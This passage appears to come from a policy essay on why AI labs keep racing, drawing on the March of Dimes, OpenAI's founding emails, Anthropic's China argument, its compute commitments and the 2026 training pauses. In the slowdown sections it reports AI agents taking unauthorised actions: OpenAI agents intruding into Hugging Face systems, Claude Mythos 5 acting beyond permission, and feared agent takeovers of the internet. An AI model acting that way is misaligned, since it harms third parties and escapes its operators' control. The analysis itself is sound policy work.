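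An AI lab whose rival has dropped out would struggle with the first phase, because nothing would have broken. The only sign of a problem would be an intelligence report or a rival's announcement, and somebody would have to treat it as a reason for review.

The third phase should be easier for a lab, which could keep selling its existing models and do more safety research. This alternative would work as the tugs and carts did in Denver only if it provided enough of the expected benefits to satisfy customers and investors.

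Denver's word "temporary" might also help a lab, since its leaders could announce a pause without admitting that they should never have raced. They would save face at home but cause some confusion abroad, because a rival deciding whether to hold back too would want to know how long the pause would last.

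## How labs have changed the rival or the reason

Denver's officials kept the airport but gave up the automated baggage system. An organisation can also keep a project but replace its rationale, as the Pentagon did when it defended a nearly constant number of missiles with three arguments in three years.

A change of reason may also be honest updating, since people ought to revise their reasons when they learn something new. People who update honestly are willing to revise the project too, because the new reason may support a smaller project, a slower one or none at all. They are replacing a rationale if they have already settled on the project and are looking for a reason that fits it.

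### The polio charity after the vaccine

The standard example is a charity that achieved its goal, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1938 to fight polio. It raised tens of millions of dollars in small gifts through 3,100 local chapters. David Sills, a researcher at Columbia University, studied its volunteers in a 1957 book, *The Volunteers*. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* links the book to a question the charity eventually had to face about what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion when they have finished the job.

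The charity's president, Basil O'Connor, had expected this since 1951, when Jonas Salk began work on a vaccine. According to *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008), he compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car was about to become obsolete. He asked Melvin Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the future. In early 1954 Gallup surveyed 2,000 people for the charity, and Columbia researchers interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. Glasser then wrote 28 criteria for a new mission. One was that the health problem should threaten people of every region and class, because the charity relied on small donations.

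On 12 April 1955, the day the charity announced that the vaccine worked, O'Connor said it was considering mental health as its next field, according to an oral history interview from Columbia University. He and his advisers later rejected the idea, partly because volunteers would have had little to do and the stigma might have put donors off. In July 1958 he announced a programme that added arthritis and birth defects to polio. The charity, now called March of Dimes, says he had been preparing the move for five years.

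O'Connor's early start and the research, which identified 16 neglected health problems, count in his favour. But he also thought it would be "a criminal disservice" to close such a capable organisation, and many of the criteria concerned whether a disease suited the charity. The decision to keep the charity going held even as the proposed cause changed from mental health to arthritis and birth defects within two years. O'Connor was therefore replacing the charity's rationale, though he did it openly and with unusual care.

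The charity also did little harm by continuing, so R, the expected harm in the earlier rule, was close to zero, and even modest benefits could justify carrying on. Donors could also stop giving if they no longer saw a reason to. Contributions fell for ten years from a peak of more than $64 million in 1954, and rose again only in 1965, after the charity had narrowed its mission to birth defects. Frontier labs lack both safeguards. Their own leaders describe the dangers as serious, and because customers are paying for products and investors for profits, few would withdraw if the race rationale no longer applied.

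### OpenAI and the fear of Google

OpenAI began with a named rival, Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails mostly from Musk's lawsuit against the company, with some that OpenAI published itself. The lawsuit documents are a partial record, with many passages blacked out, but they show what the founders were telling one another at the time.

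They feared that a single company would control AI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. Three days earlier he had advised that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Anyone who overestimates a rival on principle will be slow to notice when it falls behind, though the advice may be good for a start-up deciding how hard to work.

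In public the founders gave a different reason. Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group". The draft announcement of December 2015 promised to benefit humanity "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns" and did not mention Google. Outsiders could not have asked whether the race still justified the work, because nobody had told them it was a reason.

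Musk first raised China in the emails on 21 July 2017, when he forwarded a news story about Beijing's AI plans for 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and added, "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project. But eight days earlier, Brockman had told Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's, that Musk thought the non-profit structure might no longer be right, and that he and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, agreed. China was therefore an added argument for a change the founders already favoured. The threat Musk described was also theft, which is a reason to improve security rather than to move faster.

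That September, Sutskever and Brockman applied the founding argument to OpenAI itself. They told Musk that the goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" and that they shared his fear of one under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They said it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. Musk broke off the talks within minutes. The two men had badly wanted him as a partner, so their willingness to risk losing him is good evidence that they sincerely feared concentrated control.

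The race rationale came under strain in 2018 even though Google had not weakened. In January Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and a day later that its chance of being a counterweight was small but not zero. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on AI at Tesla, warned that a lab that could not compete but kept publishing its research might be helping Google for free. In terms of the earlier rule, Musk was saying that p, the reduction in the rival's chance of winning, was close to zero, and Karpathy that it might be negative. Both recommended a larger effort funded by Tesla. This was not irrational, because a larger effort could have raised p, but neither man appears to have considered closing the lab.

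After Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI made a different public argument. Its draft charter, which Altman sent to Musk that April, names no rival, though it promises to stop competing with a careful project that was close to success. It gives influence as the reason for working at the frontier, on the grounds that OpenAI could not deal with AGI's effects on society through policy and safety advocacy alone.

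In March 2019 OpenAI dropped its claim to be free of financial obligations, saying it needed billions of dollars for computing power and had been unable to raise that much as a non-profit. The need was real, and Musk had said the same. But in 2015 Altman had wanted researchers' financial rewards to be "uncorrelated to what they build", to reduce conflicts of interest. Under the new plan, employees would receive a return if OpenAI succeeded. The plan limited how many board members could hold a stake and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, but most of the staff would now lose money if OpenAI decided to stop.

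Google now has serious rivals in AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic is winning the race and beating OpenAI at its own game. If OpenAI's founders feared a Google monopoly, that threat has largely gone, perhaps partly because OpenAI exists. Like the polio charity, OpenAI has at least partly achieved its founding purpose and is now far larger than that purpose requires.

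### Anthropic adds China to its first reason

By Amodei's account, Anthropic's founders did not originally justify the company by a race. In his November 2026 essay, he writes that the risks of AI depend on how companies build it, and that a company that built it carefully could set an example for the others. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it ever meant building safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. For instance, when recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He is describing the founding six years later, so his account may make the reasoning tidier than it was.

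This argument needs competitors but not a dangerous rival. If a Chinese lab collapsed, Anthropic could still set an example for Google and OpenAI. The argument would fail if other companies ignored the example, or if Anthropic's presence sped up the field enough to do more harm than the example did good. Amodei acknowledges the second problem, which arises because the example works best when Anthropic leads, and a leader speeds up everyone else. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but he doesn't say what record would have counted against it.

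Amodei (2025) and a co-author made the argument from China in a Wall Street Journal article of 6 January 2025, warning that China was trying to catch up and urging the incoming Trump administration to establish "a historic advantage" through active development and strong export controls. In December, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper made the case at length. Up to that point, the company mainly used China to argue for keeping chips out of Chinese hands.

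In September 2026 the argument was also used to limit how far the United States could slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and reads him as letting the democracies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Amodei repeated in November that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic had added a second reason without dropping its original one.

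Amodei rightly dropped an objection to slowing down once it no longer applied. In his September essay, he maintains that the pause people proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are worth studying, so extra time would be useful, and he now wants to slow the pace.

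### Has the Chinese threat weakened?

Under Amodei's rule, the room for a slowdown depends on the American lead. Whether that lead has grown depends on what one measures.

The best American models are only a little ahead. In May 2026 Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months", but warned that such estimates are uncertain. In late October Parrack (2026) also put it at a few months in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought.

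Others think China is closing even this gap. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 percent. The article also quotes JPMorgan analysts, who found that open models released over the summer, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came close to the American frontier and were much cheaper to run, but that the United States still led in capability.

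A gap in benchmark scores is hard to convert into time. A gap of 2.7 percentage points equals less than three months if scores rise by one point a month, but nine months if the tests are nearly solved and scores rise by only 0.3 points a month. Estimates in points and estimates in months may therefore be compatible, and neither suggests that Chinese labs are falling too far behind to compete.

The comparison is very different for computing power. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. On that forecast, the American advantage is growing.

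Parrack also estimates how much speed this buys. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speed advantage is smaller because researchers cannot usefully run everything in parallel. These two figures imply that speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power:

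relative speed ≈ √(relative computing power)

An American lab that halved the computing power it spent on research would still have 1.75 times as much as its Chinese counterpart and be about 1.3 times as fast. It could cut its research computing by about 70 percent in total before the two were level. If these estimates are right, a moderate slowdown would barely raise China's chance of winning.

The result depends on how China organises its labs. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. If three equal Chinese labs pooled theirs, the American lab's advantage would shrink from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its research would be only 8 percent faster, leaving almost no room to slow down. Parrack also considers that export controls might fail.

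More chips would still help the United States if its models lost their lead. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power, China has one, and each country uses half a unit for research. That leaves the United States 8.5 units to run its models and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack expects this advantage to provide far more AI workers for the economy and the military, which would limit the harm from a Chinese model that was equally good or slightly better.

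Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in late 2025, equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, but Chinese models are much closer to American ones than that. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and "distillation attacks", in which labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own on them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing such copying, but if it is right, American progress is speeding up Chinese progress. An American lab that slowed down would then give its rivals less to copy, and would lose less of its lead than a simple comparison of speeds suggests.

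Bauschard objects that people who worry about a Chinese lead rarely specify what China would lead in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI running in more factories, and turning a model into military power also takes minerals, energy, engineers and supply lines. He judges a lead by whether it lets one side do something to the other that the other cannot counter, and for how long. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he adds that a very large American lead, which would give the United States room to slow down, could also make Beijing think it was running out of time to act and provoke the conflict the lead was meant to prevent.

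China's stated aims have not changed much. President Xi Jinping said in Washington in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called for cooperation and criticised "vicious competition". Anthropic points to AI+, a national programme for spreading AI through the economy, and to military strategists who hope AI will help China's forces catch up with and eventually surpass US forces. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in July. None of this amounts to a declared sprint to superintelligence or an offer to accept limits.

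Diplomacy has moved slightly further. In July an analyst quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* expected the two governments to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. When Xi visited Washington on 24–26 September, the governments established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match except that the White House used "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Both set a November deadline for the next exchange. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

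A hotline may keep an accident from turning into a crisis, which would reduce one danger of racing, but it does not oblige anyone to build more slowly. n-tv's *China und USA richten Hotline für KI-Vorfälle ein* (2026) reports that Trump wanted AI development to stay exactly as it was. In autumn 2026, neither government had agreed to any limits.

American officials continue to reject a halt. On 15 September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that labs should be accountable for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead. In the press, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) attacked even a slowdown. Johnson is probably right about a long unilateral halt, which would outlast a lead of a few months. His argument is much weaker against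 a partial slowdown by labs with several times their rivals' computing power.

The Chinese threat has weakened in computing power, where the American advantage is large and apparently growing, but not clearly in anything else. The labs are therefore not yet an example of a project that has continued after its rival is gone. But the evidence suggests that they could slow down without losing the race, and doing so would be consistent with the China argument as Amodei made it in September.

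### A test for replacement

Two questions help to tell honest updating from swapping one rationale for another. Did the new reason appear only after the old one had failed? And would the people who hold it say what evidence would count against it?

Neither answer is conclusive. A careful planner may prepare a second reason early, as O'Connor did, and an honest person may find a good reason at a convenient time. As an invented example, suppose that half of all changes of reason are replacements, and that the new reason arrives late in 80 percent of replacements but only 30 percent of honest updates. A late arrival then raises the chance of replacement from 50 to about 73 percent. If people who replace a reason are also twice as likely to refuse to name evidence against the new one, a refusal raises the chance to about 84 percent. This calculation treats the two signs as independent, but it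 shows how each can strengthen a suspicion.

After a poor result, somebody without a stake in the project should weigh the new reason again. The reason may still be true, because people can choose a reason for convenience and happen to be right.

| Holder | Newer reason | Had the old reason failed first? | Evidence named against the new reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio charity, 1958 | Arthritis and birth defects | Yes, but planning began before the vaccine succeeded | Criteria for rejecting a disease, none for closing |
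| OpenAI, 2017 | China might take its work | No, the founders still feared Google | None in the published emails |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Influence from the frontier | Partly, since Musk doubted it could match Google | A careful rival close to success |
| Anthropic, 2025–26 | China must not lead | No, it still defends its first reason | The size of the lead limits a slowdown, but nothing ends the argument |

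Anthropic was using the China argument at least 20 months before Amodei called for a slowdown, so he did not invent the argument to limit one. Chhabra also testified that since September 2025 Anthropic had refused to serve companies anywhere in the world with majority owners based in China and other restricted regions. The argument suits Anthropic, but the company's willingness to turn away customers over it makes it more likely that the company believes it.

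The second question is harder for Anthropic. Its May paper describes Chinese labs being close behind as a danger that calls for urgent action, and their shortage of chips as a "breakaway opportunity" to secure the lead. In the paper's favourable scenario for 2028, American models have the long lead that Anthropic wants and are pulling further away. Anthropic presents this as time to set rules and does not say that anyone uses it to slow down. The paper recommends export controls and action against distillation, not faster training, so Anthropic can consistently want them in both cases. But the paper does not say how far behind China would have to fall before the argument no longer applied. Amodei's September rule is an improvement, because it ties the permitted slowdown to something that outsiders can try to measure.

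Officials in Washington have kept the same reason, so the timing question does not apply to them. According to Qi, Johnson named no lead large enough to allow a moratorium. If no lead would be enough, his argument does not depend on how China is doing.

Many critics of the labs make claims about motive, which should be tested in the same way. Chinese commentators quoted in Asia Times said in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared falling behind. In September, Chinese experts interviewed by Qi said that American companies wanted to slow down because they were anxious about China, and that both they and the officials who refused to slow down wanted to contain it. If talking, slowing down and refusing to slow down all confirm the theory that rivalry with China drives American decisions, it is hard to see what would refute it. One of the experts, Ma Jihua, did make a prediction that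 could be proved wrong, which was that no company would actually slow down. Parrack mentions forced pauses and a cancelled release at OpenAI, but these are only weak evidence against the prediction because they resulted from safety failures rather than a general policy of restraint.

The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of exploiting real geopolitical risks to justify regulation that would cement its own dominance. This accusation is partly testable. If only Anthropic could cope with the rules, its competitors should oppose them, but Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. A defender could reply that the rules would protect all large labs from smaller ones. That is possible, but it changes the accusation, and anyone who makes the new version should say what would disprove it.

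Karpf can also point to a motive, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two profitable quarters. But he objects mainly to letting the industry police itself, and that objection would hold even if Amodei's concern were entirely genuine. Parrack, who supports pacing, was at first unsure whether the United States could risk it. He sets out several ways the argument from computing power could fail, so readers would know to reconsider it if export controls collapsed or China pooled its chips.

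## Why labs continue and what has made them slow down

Chinese labs are still competing, so nobody knows yet what American labs would do if China dropped out. But American labs slowed down several times in 2026, and the cause of each slowdown is a clue to why the labs otherwise keep going.

### Four explanations for continuing

One explanation is escalation of commitment. A lab's leaders may have spent years telling staff, investors and governments that they have to race, and would find it hard to admit that the case has weakened. Another is justified persistence, in which leaders have reconsidered the remaining reasons and still think they should go on. Labs may also face a collective-action problem, in which each would stop if all the others did but sees little point in stopping alone. Or they may continue for financial reasons, including revenue, investment, share offerings and contracts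 for computing power.

More than one of these can be true of the same lab, but they lead to different expectations about what it would do if its circumstances changed.

| Explanation | If the rival threat falls | If the leaders change | If all rivals verifiably stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation of commitment | Continues, often with a new reason | More likely to slow down or stop | Continues, at least for a while |
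| Justified persistence | Slows or stops if the other benefits no longer outweigh the danger | Little change, if the successors see the same evidence | Slows or stops, unless the other benefits are large |
| Collective-action problem | Continues while any strong competitor does | Little change | Stops too |
| Money | Continues while customers and investors pay | Little change under the same contracts and investors | Continues, perhaps faster, to win their customers |

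The best test of these explanations would be a verified stop by every rival. A lab would stop too if it had only been waiting for the others, but it might speed up if it wanted their customers. The collapse of China's labs would be a weaker test, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with one another. A change of chief executive would help test for escalation of commitment, since California's banks wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers left.

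Anthropic may not change leaders for a long time. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, an entity formed by the company's seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The blogger Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

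A worried lab can also decide to continue without being biased. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley imagines a lab that thinks AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well if the lab builds it quickly, and 60 percent if anyone else does. With an even chance of building it first, the lab would put the chance of a good outcome at 70 percent if it stays in the race and 60 percent if it leaves, so stopping alone looks worse.

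The argument's weak point is its assumption that the lab's presence doesn't make everyone else hurry. If the lab's presence lowers the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points whoever wins, staying in the race gives a 60 percent chance, no better than leaving. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes this objection to Anthropic's strategy of leading by example. He adds that Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

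### Money already spent and money still owed

Anthropic's 2026 filings contain the most detailed figures on what a frontier lab would lose by slowing down. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in the first half of the year the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research on future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers.

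Revenue has grown fast enough to pay for most of this. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes its third-quarter figures from the amended filing of 2 November. Revenue was $17.0 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations.

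By then Anthropic had promised to pay about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Reports on the October filing gave lower totals, partly because Anthropic signed more contracts afterwards and partly because reporters counted different things. Kahn put cloud computing alone at $475 billion or more, and the total with chip leases at up to $750 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion across seven contracts and found that Anthropic could not cancel $441 billion (70 percent) of it.

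The full $895 billion is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Spread evenly over 20 years, it would be $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of annual revenue at that rate. Anthropic could afford this if its sales held up, but most of its customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. In June it had only about $10.8 billion in future revenue under signed contracts. It told investors that it had to "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

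Anthropic has yet to pay these commitments, but it would owe much of the money even if it stopped. They are therefore neither sunk costs nor simply a cost of continuing. Suppose a lab needs computing power worth 40 to train its next model, which will bring in 50. The gain from continuing instead of stopping depends on its contract for the computing power.

| Terms of the contract | Gain from continuing | Decision if the expected harm is 30 |
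|---|---|---|
| The lab can cancel | 50 − 40 = 10 | Stop |
| The lab must pay either way | 50 | Continue |
| The lab must pay, but can earn 25 from other uses of the chips | 50 − 25 = 25 | Stop |

This calculation doesn't include money spent on earlier models. Even if a lab's leaders ignored sunk costs completely, the lab could still continue because of a contract it had signed, and the time to question that contract was before signing it. An outsider who sees only that the lab won't stop could easily mistake this for escalation of commitment.

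Anthropic's position probably resembles the last row. It can use its chips to serve customers or study safety, and any chips it frees up are valuable while it is renting extra computing at high short-term prices. Cutting its short-term rentals by a little over 11 percent in the third quarter would have saved the $567 million it lost. A modest slowdown in research could therefore improve its finances for a while.

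A long slowdown would be riskier for Anthropic than a short one. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Those rivals are the companies competing for its customers, so the pressure would remain even if every Chinese lab closed. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares, enough to survive a pause of several months. But if a pause drove away most of its customers, Anthropic would start to resemble the utility behind the Shoreham nuclear plant, which had huge bills and too little income to pay them.

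*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so they would bear only part of the harm, like the labs in Gan's model.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law doesn't require it to put its shareholders first. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. They could accept a costly pause, but this duty doesn't specify when they must.

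### The slowdowns of 2026

Governments and labs slowed different things, from public access to the first stage of training.

| When | What slowed | Trigger | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early summer | Public access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the full rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Government restrictions | Several weeks for Anthropic's models | GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers |
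| July | OpenAI's model training | Its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face | Temporary | Altman spoke only of training |
| Summer | Some of Anthropic's training of unreleased models | Two incidents, at least one involving its own model | Several weeks | Other training |
| Autumn | General release of new Anthropic frontier models | Weak safeguards against misuse | Until the safeguards improve | Models already on sale |
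| Autumn | Full use of one frontier model inside Anthropic | Need for more testing and better monitoring | Open-ended | Limited internal use |
| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | A higher standard for alignment and security | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

The government imposed the early-summer restrictions on the labs. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended the two models to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6 after officials found capabilities like those that had worried them in Anthropic's models. These measures limited who could use finished models, which is different from slowing the development of new ones.

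In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted to be able to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now. The letter therefore doesn't count as a slowdown, but it is evidence that many people inside the labs saw a problem no single lab could solve. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said the labs had to coordinate to survive.

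The same month, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the labs might have to pace AI development so that society had time to prepare for new capabilities.

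Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on 2 September that Anthropic had also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. In the autumn, safety failures at OpenAI led to further pauses and a cancelled release. Dearnaley guesses that OpenAI lost about as much time to these as Anthropic later gave up voluntarily.

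### Amodei's two proposals

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared a repeat of the Hugging Face incident with more capable agents. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every lab to act as if the incident had happened to it.

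He proposed three steps, which the labs and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Every lab gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whatever the others did.
2. Labs in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

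Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between labs would be legally difficult without government support. The favourable responses from Altman and Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, make a common slowdown more likely. But a lab caught in a collective-action problem would be waiting for proof that its rivals had slowed down, which these responses don't provide.

By November, Amodei had moved on to proposing a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, along with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a way to control the pace of frontier development. Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

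Amodei considered two methods of pacing. The government could cap the computing power that labs use for AI research, or it could block a model that crosses a capability threshold before its safety and security have caught up. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei prefers blocking because it gives companies an incentive to make their technology safer. Lifland has more confidence in a cap. He doubts that officials can avoid contested judgements about risk while the science is so immature, and a cap would not require them to decide whether a particular model was safe.

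### What Anthropic delayed in November

News outlets disagreed about what Anthropic had postponed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training. Johnson reported that the company was pausing the public release of its latest model for six weeks and limiting its employees' use of it.

In the essay passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", moving it from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning follows, and teaches the model to do things such as write code and solve science problems. The delay therefore concerned a model that Anthropic had not started to pretrain, so there was nothing yet to release.

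Johnson's version seems to merge this with the essay's separate passage about finished models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It had also held back one model from full use by its own staff. Amodei gave neither measure a six-week limit.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved. They came from the teams that do most to advance frontier AI. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the time lost to the delay. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety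 and security progress by January.

He also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would not use a new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training it, though Anthropic could still use its older models.

### Danger from the labs' own models

When the labs slowed their training, they cited their models' behaviour or weak safety and security. None said that a rival had fallen behind. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted Anthropic's pretraining delay, so the trigger was a judgement that the next model needed better protection than the company could then provide.

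People don't always give their real reasons, but the timing supports the ones the labs gave. The summer pauses came soon after incidents in which a lab's own systems misbehaved, while estimates of the American lead over China barely changed between May and October. On 30 November Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A change in the lead is therefore a poor explanation for the pauses.

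In the earlier rule, R rose while pL stayed about the same. If R rises from 20 to 30 in the original example, the threshold p* rises from 0.15 to 0.25, so a project that was worth continuing at p = 0.2 no longer is, unless someone can make it safer. Pausing to fix the problem is a sensible way to bring R back down, and it is what a lab would do if its persistence was justified.

A comfortable lead may still have made it easier to pause. Dearnaley thinks Anthropic had become less worried about China because the American labs had made their models harder to copy and were speeding up their own research. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei answers the China objection partly by saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If so, the labs paused because of the danger, and their lead reduced the risk of pausing. Separating the two effects would require knowing whether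 the labs would have paused after the same incidents if a Chinese competitor had been level with them.

The threat from a rival can also slow a lab down, although politicians usually cite it as a reason to hurry. One of the main purposes of the November delay was to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. The more capable a model is, the more a rival would gain by stealing it. The rival threat was also a reason for the early-summer export controls, which restricted American models at least partly to control which foreigners could use them.

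The slowdowns of 2026 support the hypothesis that danger from a lab's own models can make it slow down even when its rival hasn't weakened. They can't show whether labs would carry on as before if a rival did weaken. The evidence on that still comes from the older weapons and space programmes.

The pauses are also evidence against the strongest version of the escalation explanation, in which leaders dismiss bad news about their project. Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some training and told the public why. But a lab can respond to problems without ever reconsidering the project itself, as the Shoreham utility did during its year-long halt. Amodei's test for January, whether Anthropic has made enough progress on safety and security, concerns when to train the next model. He still considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

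### Were the slowdowns too small to matter?

Lifland's group estimated how much time the November measures would gain before two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The estimates are medians with a wide range around them.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
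| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks later for AI research, 4 weeks for white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait, if it becomes law in January 2027 | About 2 months later for AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |

The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because research continues. When pretraining starts in January, Anthropic will know more than it did in November and can make better use of the same chips. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. His estimate concerns when AI would become dangerous, while Amodei was talking about the next AI model's schedule when he said research will fall well short of making up all the lost time. The two views are compatible because one AI model can be several weeks late without delaying dangerous AI by much.

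Six weeks also looks short by Amodei's own standard. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment. Even if the entire pretraining delay counted toward that extra time, six weeks would be only 6 to 12 percent of it.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needed to stop. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that AI could reach a decisive level after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days at most.

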